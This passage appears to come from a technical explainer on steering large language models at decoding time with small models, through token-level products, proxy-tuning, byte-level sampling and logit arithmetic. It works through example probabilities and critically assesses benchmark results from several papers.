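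So two departures from the theory partly cancel. Training leaves the aligner close to an imitation of the target, and the sampler then uses it as if it were the target. But this loses much of the benefit of multiplying the two models' probabilities. If the small model chooses the token, its abilities limit the choice, and the large model contributes only a list of acceptable options.

### The gate

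For aligners below 7 billion parameters, the software samples from M alone wherever KL(M ‖ Q) exceeds 0.1. The aligners in the paper's main results have 1 or 3 billion parameters, so this rule applies to all of them.

In the running example, the divergence is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.3) = 0.76

The software would therefore ignore the aligner and answer "No" 60% of the time. This happens because the aligner gives "Sure" such a high probability.

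Pinsker's inequality shows how little the two models can disagree at a step that passes the gate. Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens, is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. At steps that pass the gate, this is at most √0.05, or about 0.22. If M begins a refusal with probability 0.6 and the aligner gives refusals a probability below about 0.38, the gate excludes the aligner at that step.

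Suppose the aligner's probabilities were (0.4, 0.45, 0.15). "Sure" would still be more probable than "No" under the aligner, but the divergence would be only 0.08. The exact product would be (0.615, 0.346, 0.038). "No" becomes slightly more probable than under M alone because the two models are now similar, and multiplying them mostly sharpens M. At a guidance weight of 1, "Sure" overtakes "No" in the product only if the aligner gives "Sure" more than twice the probability of "No". That requires a divergence of at least 0.21, so no aligner that passes the gate could make "Sure" more probable than "No" in the product.

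With many candidates, the masking shortcut would draw from (0.4, 0.45, 0.15), so "Sure" would be the most likely token. When the gate and the shortcut are used together, the software in effect switches between the two models. It uses M where they disagree and the small model, restricted to M's shortlist, where they roughly agree.

The gate seems poorly suited to alignment training, which changes only a small share of tokens. A good aligner should differ sharply from M at those tokens, and the gate would then exclude it. The aligner can still influence the response gradually, because divergences add up. A hundred tokens just under the limit could have a total divergence of nearly 10, enough to change the style of an answer considerably. The paper doesn't report how many tokens pass the gate, but it does report higher win rates with the aligner than without it. The influence therefore isn't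 negligible, though those results are weak evidence for the product itself.

### Speed

Both models have to process every token, even where the gate excludes the aligner, because the gate uses Q to compute the divergence. Within a step, neither model depends on the other's output, so they can run in parallel. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, a 1-billion-parameter aligner adds an eighth to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model, and a 3-billion-parameter aligner adds about a fifth to that of a 14-billion-parameter model.

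The paper compares its method's delay with that of Aligner, a small model introduced by Ji and colleagues in 2024 that reads the question and the large model's finished answer, then writes a corrected answer. Aligner doesn't multiply probabilities, despite its name. All three systems below used the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a prompt of 126 tokens.

| System | Seconds to first token | Tokens per second |
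|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.022 | 17.50 |
| Large model, then rewriting by Aligner (1B) | 10.14 | 25.15 |
| Residual Alignment Model (1B aligner) | 0.31 | 21.90 |

Aligner's delay is unavoidable if the large model has to finish first. At 17.5 tokens per second, 10.14 seconds is enough for about 177 tokens, the length of an ordinary answer, and a longer answer would mean a longer wait. The Residual Alignment Model's delay of 0.31 seconds does not depend on the length of the answer. It is 14 times the delay of the large model alone, but few users would notice it.

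The throughput column is harder to believe. The Residual Alignment Model produced 25% more tokens per second than the large model alone, although it runs both that model and a second one for every token. The paper doesn't explain why. The large model's own figures are also odd, because its first token took 0.022 seconds, while an average token at 17.5 per second takes 0.057. Differences in software or in how the paper timed the runs could explain both oddities. The gap between ten seconds and a third of a second is too large for such differences to explain, but the throughput figures can't show how much a second model slows generation.

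### Training savings and running costs

An aligner takes less computation to train than the large model, but running it adds computation to every response, so the saving shrinks with use. The paper's unit of computation is one run of the 8-billion-parameter model over an example. On supervised data, training the aligner takes 2.25 fewer units per example than fine-tuning the large model, but generating M's response to the prompt takes at least one unit, so the saving is at most 1.25 units. In use, the 1-billion-parameter aligner adds an eighth of a unit per response of similar length. Ten responses therefore cancel the saving from one training example, and about 1.2 million cancel the saving from the 120,000 UltraChat conversations in the experiments.

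M generates nothing when training uses preference data. DPO takes 8 units per pair, four to run the model in training and its frozen reference on both answers and four for the backward passes. Using an aligner instead saves 7.25 of these units. By the same calculation, the break-even point is 58 responses per pair, or almost 10 million for the 169,000 examples from Anthropic-HH. These figures are rough, since generating text usually makes poorer use of hardware than training does. They suggest that an aligner saves computation when each version of a system has modest traffic or when developers revise it often. For one heavily used model, fine-tuning would soon take less computation overall.

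Memory limits can determine whether to train a large model or steer it with an aligner, regardless of the total computation each requires. The experiments stopped at proposal models of 8 and 14 billion parameters because the comparison models had to be trained, and these were the largest in their families that could be trained on one machine with eight A800 graphics processors. Running a frozen model takes much less memory than training it.

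### One vocabulary and access to probabilities

The two models must share a vocabulary and also split the text so far into the same tokens, since each continues from the token sequence the software gives it. The Residual Alignment Model therefore takes both models from one family, either Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5. The experiments in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), which introduced proxy-tuning, also use a single family, steering Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with Llama 2 models of 7 billion.

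Models with the same family name may not share a vocabulary. Llama 2 and Llama 3, for example, have different ones. The problem is worse with closed models, because their owners may not disclose the vocabulary and there is often no small model from the same family to train as an aligner.

The exact product also needs M's probability for every token that might be drawn. If an interface returns only the few most probable tokens, software can rescale the product over those tokens, which excludes all others as a narrow nucleus does. If the interface returns only finished text, token-by-token steering is impossible. Aligner still works then, because it takes the answer as text and can split it into its own tokens.

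*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several other ways to handle a vocabulary mismatch. Some methods match tokens between vocabularies by their spelling or by the models' internal features. Others use only the tokens that both vocabularies share, or have each model write several tokens and then pick the best continuation. Developers can also retrain a model to use another tokeniser. All of these keep the steering but approximate one of the models, so they may distort the distribution that the original model would have given. Retraining looks the most natural choice for the aligner, which is small and needs training anyway.

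### Steering one byte at a time

Hayase and colleagues developed an alternative, ByteSampler, that works with bytes instead of tokens and leaves both models unchanged. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. If software can turn each model's next-token probabilities into next-byte probabilities, any two models share a vocabulary of 256 entries, plus special tokens such as the one that ends a reply.

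This is difficult because most bytes fall in the middle of a token. Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor". The small model OLMo 2 (1B) has a single token for " world", including the space, so its training data never split the word into " wor" and "ld". If software splits the text that way, the model gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03, so the word appears about sixty times less likely once its first letters are in the text.

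ByteSampler avoids this by considering every way in which the tokeniser could have split the text:

1. It lists the valid token sequences that cover the text so far, letting only the last token run past the end.
2. It computes each sequence's probability under the model.
3. It groups the sequences by the first byte after the text, adds up the probabilities in each group and rescales the totals.

For "Hello wor", a sequence ending in " world" counts towards "l" as the next byte, and one ending in " worry" counts towards "r". The list of all such sequences would normally grow exponentially with the length of the text. Hayase and colleagues prove that it stays small for the common type of tokeniser that builds tokens by merging frequent pairs, because more text can change only the last few splits. On average, their method runs the model on 0.72 more tokens than ordinary tokenisation does.

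The conversion is exact except for the probability a model gives to splits its tokeniser would never produce. That probability is small in practice. Blocking such splits changed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2's prediction loss by less than 0.0003 per byte, out of about 1.06. The correction for broken-off words makes a much larger difference. In a code-writing test with prompts that stop at random points, a small Qwen3 model solved 56.5% of problems with ordinary sampling and 82.4% with ByteSampler.

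Even if each model is converted to bytes exactly, the combination can change, because rescaling after every byte gives a different product from rescaling after every token. Suppose M gives the words "No", "Sure" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the aligner gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If each word is one token, the rescaled product is (0.222, 0.667, 0.111). With bytes, the first choice is between "N" and "S". M gives these 0.6 and 0.4, the aligner gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and the rescaled product gives "N" 0.143. After "S", the rescaled product gives "u" 0.857, so the three words have final probabilities of (0.143, 0.735, 0.122).

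This happens for the same reason that the token-level product differs from the sequence-level one. The calculation at the first byte doesn't account for the two models partly disagreeing about what follows "S". Smaller steps create more chances for this error, so a guidance weight that works well for tokens may be wrong for bytes, even with the same aligner. Chan and colleagues also combine models in byte space, but their sequential Monte Carlo method corrects for such errors, whichever tokenisers the models use.

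Temperature and top-p also have different effects when applied to bytes rather than tokens. ByteSampler can instead apply them to each model's tokens before converting them to bytes, which reproduces ordinary sampling from that model. In the code-writing test, the byte versions did slightly better, scoring 81.0% against 79.0% at a temperature of 0.7.

The main drawback is speed, because the model has to run once per byte. Hayase and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write 512 bytes after a prompt of 127 tokens. Ordinary sampling took 2.85 seconds, and byte sampling took 13.7 seconds. This slowdown of almost five times is close to the prompt's average token length of five bytes, so the conversion itself adds little time.

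### Steering Llama with OLMo

Hayase and colleagues used ByteSampler to steer a model from one family with small models from another. The proposal model was the untuned Llama 3.1 (8B). Instead of a single aligner, they used proxy-tuning, multiplying Llama's probability for each byte by the ratio of the probability from the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 (1B) to the probability from its untuned version. They prompted the tuned model in its usual chat format and the two untuned models in a plain question-and-answer format.

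| Test | Llama 3.1 (8B), untuned | OLMo 2 (1B), tuned | Llama steered by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, % correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On mathematics and general knowledge, the steered model did far better than either model alone, by margins much too large to come from the choice of questions. The mathematics result is more convincing because the untuned Llama, given five worked examples, already solved over half the problems, so the small models must have added something to an existing ability. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the untuned Llama was given no examples and scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. It probably knew many of the answers but failed to reason its way to a clear choice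 in the expected form, a problem that a small tuned model is well suited to correct.

The steered model and the small tuned one have the same score on AlpacaEval, although Hayase and colleagues write that the steered model is consistently better. On that benchmark, the large model's extra capacity brought no measurable gain over using the 1-billion-parameter model alone, which would have taken far less compute. They also didn't repeat the experiment with small models from the Llama 3 family, which could have steered Llama token by token. The results therefore show that steering can work across vocabularies, but not how much the move to bytes reduces quality.

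ByteSampler works with the tokenisers of Llama 3 and 4, Qwen, DeepSeek and OLMo, among others, but not with those of Gemma or Kimi K2. It also needs the complete next-token distribution to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with a given byte, so it solves the vocabulary problem only for open models.

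## Proxy-tuning and other logit arithmetic

A correction for a large model can also come from a small model that someone has already tuned. Proxy-tuning runs three models at every step: the large untuned model M, a small tuned model Q⁺, and the same small model before tuning, Q⁻. With m, q⁺ and q⁻ for their logits, the software draws the next token from

P(v | s) = softmax( m(v) + q⁺(v) − q⁻(v) )

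In terms of probabilities, this multiplies M by Q⁺ / Q⁻ and rescales the result. Logit arithmetic is the general name for adding and subtracting models' logits.

Take the request for help with moving house again, and suppose the small model already tended to agree before anyone tuned it.

| First token | M | Q⁻ | Q⁺ | Q⁺ / Q⁻ | Proxy-tuning | Plain product M · Q⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.222 |
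| Sure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Maybe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.111 |

Tuning left the small model's probability for "Sure" unchanged at 0.6. The plain product still more than doubles M's probability for "Sure", because the small model already gave that token a high probability before tuning. Proxy-tuning uses the ratio of the small model's tuned and untuned probabilities, so the 0.6 cancels. "Sure" still gains a little, but only because "No" loses probability. The probability of "Maybe", the only token that tuning made more likely, doubles.

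The ratios add up to 3, so dividing by 3 turns them into a probability distribution, (0.167, 0.333, 0.5). An aligner with these probabilities and a guidance weight of 1 would give the proxy-tuning column. The same rescaling works at every step, since the total depends only on the text so far and cancels in the product. Proxy-tuning is therefore a token-level product with an aligner that exists only as the rescaled ratio of two other models. The two methods are not equivalent over whole responses, because the totals differ from step to step and no longer cancel.

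The two approaches differ in their errors and in how much training and computation they need. Developers often publish both tuned and untuned versions of a small model, in which case proxy-tuning requires no new training. However, both small models have to process every token. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models roughly doubles the computation per token of a 13-billion-parameter model, but adds only a fifth to that of a 70-billion-parameter one.

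Errors that both small models share cancel in the ratio of their probabilities. If tuning changed nothing, that ratio is 1 for every token and M keeps its own distribution, whereas multiplying M's probabilities by the small model's would usually sharpen it. Errors that only one small model makes don't cancel, and either model can introduce them. If the errors in the two models' logits are independent and equally large, the error in the difference is about 1.4 times as large as in either.

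The ratio Q⁺/Q⁻ is least reliable for improbable tokens. Suppose M gives a token a probability of 0.001, Q⁻ gives it 0.00001 and Q⁺ gives it 0.001. The ratio is 100, which raises the token's score to 0.1 before rescaling, although none of the three models gives it a probability above 0.001 and a plain product would have almost excluded it.

### The ratio as a reward

If Q⁺ comes from preference training, the ratio has a precise meaning. If the training reached the standard target for the small model, dividing by Q⁻ leaves only the exponentiated reward and a normaliser:

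Q⁺(y | x) / Q⁻(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z_Q(x)

The normaliser Z_Q(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so multiplying the ratio by M and rescaling over whole responses cancels it. This leaves a distribution proportional to M · exp(r/β). Preference training would aim for the same distribution if applied to the large model with the same reward and β.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived the formula this way in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* and called it emulated fine-tuning. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes proxy-tuning as almost the same approach. GenARM gets the same factor from a single model because its loss has no reference model to divide out.

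Mitchell and colleagues point out that the argument applies to any tuned model, since the log of the ratio always defines some reward. That reward isn't necessarily good, because it reflects every difference between the two models, including anything the small one learned badly.

The derivation is about whole responses, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler, which rescales at every token, only approximates the result. The approximation does include some look-ahead. If Q⁺ is exactly the small model's target, its next-token probabilities satisfy

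Q⁺(v | s) / Q⁻(v | s) = W(sv) / W(s)

where W(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the endings that Q⁻ would write after s. The exact rule for the large model has the same form, but it averages over the endings that M would write. GenARM's ideal aligner counts all possible endings equally, gibberish included, so proxy-tuning's look-ahead is more sensible, though it belongs to the wrong model.

This matters when the large model can finish something that the small one can't. Suppose exp(r/β) is 9 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and that a reply to a mathematics problem can open with a quick estimate or a derivation. The small untuned model gets 20% of its estimates and 10% of its derivations right, so exp(r/β) averages 2.6 for estimates and 1.8 for derivations, and the ratio favours estimating by a factor of 1.4. If the large model also gets 20% of its estimates right but 70% of its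 derivations, its averages are 2.6 and 6.6, and the exact rule favours deriving by a factor of 2.5. Even a perfectly trained small pair would therefore push the large model towards estimates when it does better with derivations.

### Origins in toxicity control

The formula predates chat models. Liu, Sap and colleagues introduced it in *DExperts* (2021) to keep GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on about 1.4 million harmless online comments and another, the "anti-expert", on about 160,000 toxic ones. They then multiplied M by the ratio of the expert's probabilities to the anti-expert's, with a guidance weight of 2 as the exponent, and called the result a product of experts, after Hinton. Unlike in proxy-tuning, the model in the denominator was also fine-tuned, on examples of what to avoid.

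The test used 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 short continuations each, and an automatic classifier flagged toxic ones. With GPT-2 Large on its own, 52.0% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Using the harmless expert on its own lowered this only to 46.4%. Steering with the ratio lowered it to 12.8% with experts as large as M, and to 11.8% with experts based on the smallest GPT-2. The contrast between the two comment models reduced toxicity far more than training on clean text did, although the weight of 2 also amplified that contrast.

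Fluency fell somewhat. Perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable under a reference model (here a larger GPT-2), rose from 25.5 to 32.4 with the large experts and to 38.2 with the small ones. Human raters saw only the version with large experts and found its text as fluent as plain GPT-2's.

DExperts also guards against exploding ratios by discarding every token outside M's nucleus before adding the other logits, so the experts can't bring back an implausible token. Applied to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, which returned log-probabilities for only the top 100 tokens, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

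### Separating knowledge from behaviour

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula mainly to study how the scale of pretraining (the initial training on general text) and the scale of tuning each affect a model's answers. They could vary the two separately because the large untuned model and the small pair differ in size. They tested three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon) and used GPT-4 to judge the answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 factual questions.

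Steering a large untuned model with a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Steering a small untuned model with a large pair did more for helpfulness. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that scaling up pretraining mostly adds knowledge and scaling up tuning mostly adds helpfulness.

The factuality scores are rough. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 and paid human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. When the researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%.

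They also tested a guard against exploding ratios. It groups the formula as Q⁺ · (M/Q⁻) and sets M/Q⁻ to 1 for tokens outside the small tuned model's nucleus. Without the guard, answers contained 0.300 factual errors per prompt. With it, they contained 0.289 at a top-p of 0.95, but 0.352 at 0.9 and 0.348 at 0.8. The paper describes this as a mild improvement. To me it looks

 more like noise, since two of the three settings raised the error count. Either way, exploding ratios don't seem to have been a serious problem in ordinary conversation.

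The same grouping suggests a way to generate text faster. At most positions, the combined distribution is close to that of the small tuned model, so that model can write a short draft by itself. The two untuned models then process the draft in one pass, which gives the exact combined probabilities at every position, and the software keeps the draft up to the first disagreement. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair steering the 70-billion-parameter model on factual questions, drafts of eight tokens raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output, compared with 9.3 for the large model alone.

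### Steering Llama 2

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* gave the method its usual name and tested it on standard benchmarks. Q⁺ was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Q⁻ was its untuned version, and the guidance weight was 1. The comparison models, labeled "tuned" in the table, were Meta's chat versions of the larger models.

| Test | 7B tuned | 13B untuned | 13B steered | 13B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned |
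|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 2.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 23.0 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (%, lower is better) | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 38.6 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answers (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 49.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

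Proxy-tuning closed an average of 91% of the gap between the untuned and tuned models at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion, but results varied widely by task. At 70 billion parameters, it closed only 53% of the gap in mathematics but surpassed the tuned model on open-ended answers to misleading questions.

The starting point also makes the method look more effective than it is. An untuned model scores almost nothing on open-ended instructions because it doesn't behave like an assistant, and any small chat model fixes that. By the same measure, the 7-billion-parameter chat model running alone would close about 87% of the gap at 13 billion parameters and 76% at 70 billion. The large model adds the remainder, which is small at 13 billion parameters and more useful at 70 billion.

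On open-ended questions, the steered 70-billion-parameter model answered truthfully 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the tuned model. The paper suggests that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that steering leaves intact. Evasive answers count as true but uninformative, and the steered model was uninformative only one percentage point more often, so evasiveness probably explains little of its lead. However, the tuned model led by nine points on the same benchmark's multiple-choice questions, so the steered model's advantage may come more from the wording of its answers than from better-preserved knowledge.

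Raising the guidance weight from 0.2 to 2 made answers steadily more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. An analysis of individual tokens fits the view that tuning mostly changes style and reasoning. In mathematics answers, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct.

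Steering also worked with small models tuned for one task. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions scored 55.8%. Using it as Q⁺ raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 45.2% to 62.7%, close to the 63.1% the large model reached when tuned directly. For mathematics, the training solutions put the final answer after four hash symbols, a format the large model was unlikely to use without steering. More than 99.7% of steered answers used it, which shows that the ratio can make even very improbable tokens the most probable.

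Programming was the exception, as the small model did better alone than when steering a larger one in three of four comparisons. Given ten attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter code model solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark and 53.6% in another. Steering the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with it gave 65.7% and 42.8%, and steering the 70-billion-parameter version gave 70.7% and 50.6%. The paper's explanation is that more general pretraining adds little to a model that already specialises in the domain.

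The last experiment steered a closed model, GPT-3.5, on multiple-choice questions about recent news. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, which was enough to cover the answer letters A to D. Training the small Llama model on news articles raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the difference between its trained and untrained versions to GPT-3.5 raised that model's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is modest, and the researchers had found the articles by searching for the test questions. Still, the small model improved GPT-3.5 despite being much worse at the task, because the difference reflected only what the small model had learned from the articles.

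### Reasoning models

Since 2025, most work on steering with the logit differences between small models has focused on reasoning, and Hayase and colleagues' byte-level version has made the method work between models with different vocabularies. Researchers are now asking whether a small tuned model and its untuned counterpart can transfer long, self-correcting reasoning to a large model, as well as tone and format.

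In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed how reinforcement learning on mathematics changed the logits of small Qwen2.5 models, then added that change to the logits of the untuned 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Guide" means the small trained model by itself.

| Test | 32B untuned | 7B guide | 32B steered by 7B | 14B guide | 32B steered by 14B | 32B trained |
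|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.9 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

The steered model beat its guide on all six tests with both guides, by an average of just under three points each time. With the larger guide, it also came close to direct training on most tests, but clearly not on the AIME competition, the hardest. Using the 14-billion-parameter pair means running 60 billion parameters for every token, compared with 14 billion for the guide alone. The gains over the untuned model are less exact than they look, because its scores come from a single answer generated by always choosing the most probable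 token, while the others are averages over 32 random samples.

The method also worked on Llama 3.1, where an 8-billion-parameter pair raised the untuned 70-billion-parameter model's score from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, but only from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500.

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a much smaller guide, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Averaged over six tests in mathematics, science and programming, the untuned large model scored 35.0%, the guide 33.1% and the combination 42.5%, so the two models complemented each other. The steered model also began to backtrack and check its work, which the large model had hardly ever done alone. But a 32-billion-parameter model trained directly on such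 solutions scored 60.2%, so steering closed only 30% of the gap.

That is far below the 88% reported for Llama 2. The guide was 21 times smaller than the model it steered, compared with 10 times for Llama 2, and long reasoning is probably harder to transfer than a chat assistant's style. *RAST* reported better results with larger guides and a smaller change, since the untuned 32-billion-parameter model already agreed with its trained version on more than 95% of tokens.

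Zhang and colleagues also steered a model that could already reason. They added the change that further reinforcement learning had made to the small guide's logits to those of the directly trained 32-billion-parameter model. Scores rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so each gain is less than one problem.

To adapt the guide to the large model, the researchers gave the guide extra preference training on problems that one of the two models had solved and the other had not. This slightly improved results in mathematics, the subject of the problems, but lowered the programming score from 54.1% to 52.4%. It also makes the guide depend on a particular large model, which removes part of the method's appeal.

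Reinforcement learning seems well suited to this kind of transfer because it changes so few of a model's output tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model generated solutions, but the trained model's token was used wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. However, those tokens came from a fully trained model, and a pair of small models has to find the same positions while being less capable.

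Two papers from July 2026 use the ratio for training instead. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teacher's probabilities with the difference between the teacher and its own base model, and the students did consistently better in mathematics, science and programming. This supports dividing out the untuned model, although in training rather than steering. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the difference between a small model before and after training as a reward for a stronger student, and reports gains even for students that were already better than the small trained model. With this kind of training the large model is no longer frozen, but afterwards only one model has to run.

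*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) applies the idea to image and video generation. It steers a large generator by adding the difference between a small tuned generator's output and that of its untuned version at every sampling step.

### Close relatives

Decoding-time realignment applies the ratio to the model it came from. If M⁺ is the tuned version of the large model M, the rule is

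P(v | s) = M(v | s) · ( M⁺(v | s) / M(v | s) )^w / Z(s)

which is M⁺ to the power w times M to the power 1 − w, rescaled. A weight of 0 gives the untuned model and a weight of 1 the tuned one. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, show what the other values mean. As with GenARM's guidance weight, a weight of w corresponds to the standard target for a penalty of β/w. One tuned model therefore stands in for a whole series of training runs with different penalties, exactly for whole responses and approximately when the software rescales at every token.

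Suppose M is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and M⁺ is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). A weight of 0.5 gives (0.445, 0.406, 0.148), which is between the two. A weight of 2 gives (0.108, 0.602, 0.289), which goes past M⁺ in the direction of tuning. Too large a weight makes the text incoherent. When Liu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at a weight of 0 and a clear warning at 1, but at 10 the warning was no longer coherent.

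Running two large models doubles the time and memory, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find a good penalty and then training once with it. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty from ordinary training can be too strong. A weight of 2 raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 20.2% to 28.6% for a DPO-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), and from 25.2% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5 (7B). Two smaller models appeared to get worse, but the paper lists identical AlpacaEval scores for both, which suggests a copying error.

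Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the blended distribution, so that only one model has to run afterwards. They blended a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version that further training had made more concise. At a weight of 2, the resulting model used 42% fewer tokens than the original and was more accurate on all three mathematics tests.

Contrastive decoding uses no tuned model. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, divide a large model's probabilities by those of a small untuned one, reasoning that repetition and drifting off topic are worse in small models. But the ratio M/Q⁻ alone is a poor way to choose tokens. In one of their examples, the meaningless token "NetMessage" gets the highest score because its probability under the large model, though only 3 in a billion, is about 37,500 times its probability under the small one. Conversely,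 both models predict the second half of "unicorn" with near certainty, so the ratio gives it no boost.

Li and colleagues solve both problems by considering only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the top token under the large model. They then search for the continuation with the highest total score instead of sampling. Human raters judged the resulting text more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent.

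Proxy-tuning contains the same contrast, since M · Q⁺ / Q⁻ is also the small tuned model Q⁺ multiplied by M/Q⁻. It needs the cut-off less because tuning changes the probabilities of few tokens. If Q⁺ and Q⁻ give "NetMessage" the same tiny probability, the two cancel, leaving M's probability of 3 in a billion.

In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) put many of these rules into one framework. A user writes a formula such as M + Q⁺ − Q⁻, in which every model has a weight. The software adds the weighted log-probabilities, divides by the sum of the weights and applies the softmax. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution P minimises the weighted sum of the KL divergences from P to the models.

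The division matters. In their notation, M + Q has weights that add up to 2, so it gives the equally weighted pool and not the sharper steering product. The weights in M + Q⁺ − Q⁻ add up to 1, so the division has no effect and the result is exactly proxy-tuning. It minimises

KL(P ‖ M) + KL(P ‖ Q⁺) − KL(P ‖ Q⁻)

without the entropy term that makes the plain product favour concentrated distributions. Weights that add up to less than 1 have the opposite effect to M + Q. One of their formulas takes a model prompted to write like a child and subtracts 0.6 times the same model prompted to write like an adult. After division by 0.4, the exponents are 2.5 and −1.5, much stronger than the formula suggests.

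As in this example, the terms can be the same model with different prompts, which requires no training. The formula 2 · M_formal − M, where M_formal is M with an instruction to be formal, is decoding-time realignment at a weight of 2, except that a prompt replaces the tuning. Dekoninck and colleagues also adapted the drafting technique to such formulas. They run the more compute-intensive models later and check several tokens at once, which reduced the number of model runs by up to 64%.

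| Method | Next-token rule before rescaling | Models run | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single aligner (Residual Alignment Model, GenARM) | M · Q^w | Large model and one small model | One small aligner |
| DExperts | M · (Q⁺ / Q⁻)^w, within M's nucleus | Large model and two small models | Two small models, on wanted and unwanted text |
| Proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning | M · Q⁺ / Q⁻ | Large model and two small models | One small model, or none if a tuned version exists |
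| Decoding-time realignment | (M⁺)^w · M^(1 − w) | Tuned and untuned large models | One tuning run of the large model |
| Contrastive decoding | M / Q⁻, for tokens plausible under M | Large model and one small model | None |
| Language model arithmetic | Any product of powers with exponents that add up to 1 | One run for each model or prompt in the formula | None for prompts, otherwise whatever each model needs |

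## How well small models steer larger ones

Weak-to-strong guidance means using a smaller model to steer a larger frozen model as it generates text. "Weak" usually refers only to size. A small tuned model may write better answers on a particular task than a large model with little tuning.

A useful pair should score higher than either of its members. If the small tuned model does as well by itself, running the large one wastes computation. The other test is how much of the gain from tuning the large model directly the pair recovers:

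recovered share = (steered − untuned) / (tuned − untuned)

All three scores are for the large model. A share of 100% means steering works as well as direct tuning. The share is unreliable when direct tuning changes the score only slightly, because small random errors can then shift it a lot. It also looks better when the untuned model scores near zero, as with proxy-tuning's average of about 90% on Llama 2.

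### The Residual Alignment Model on supervised data

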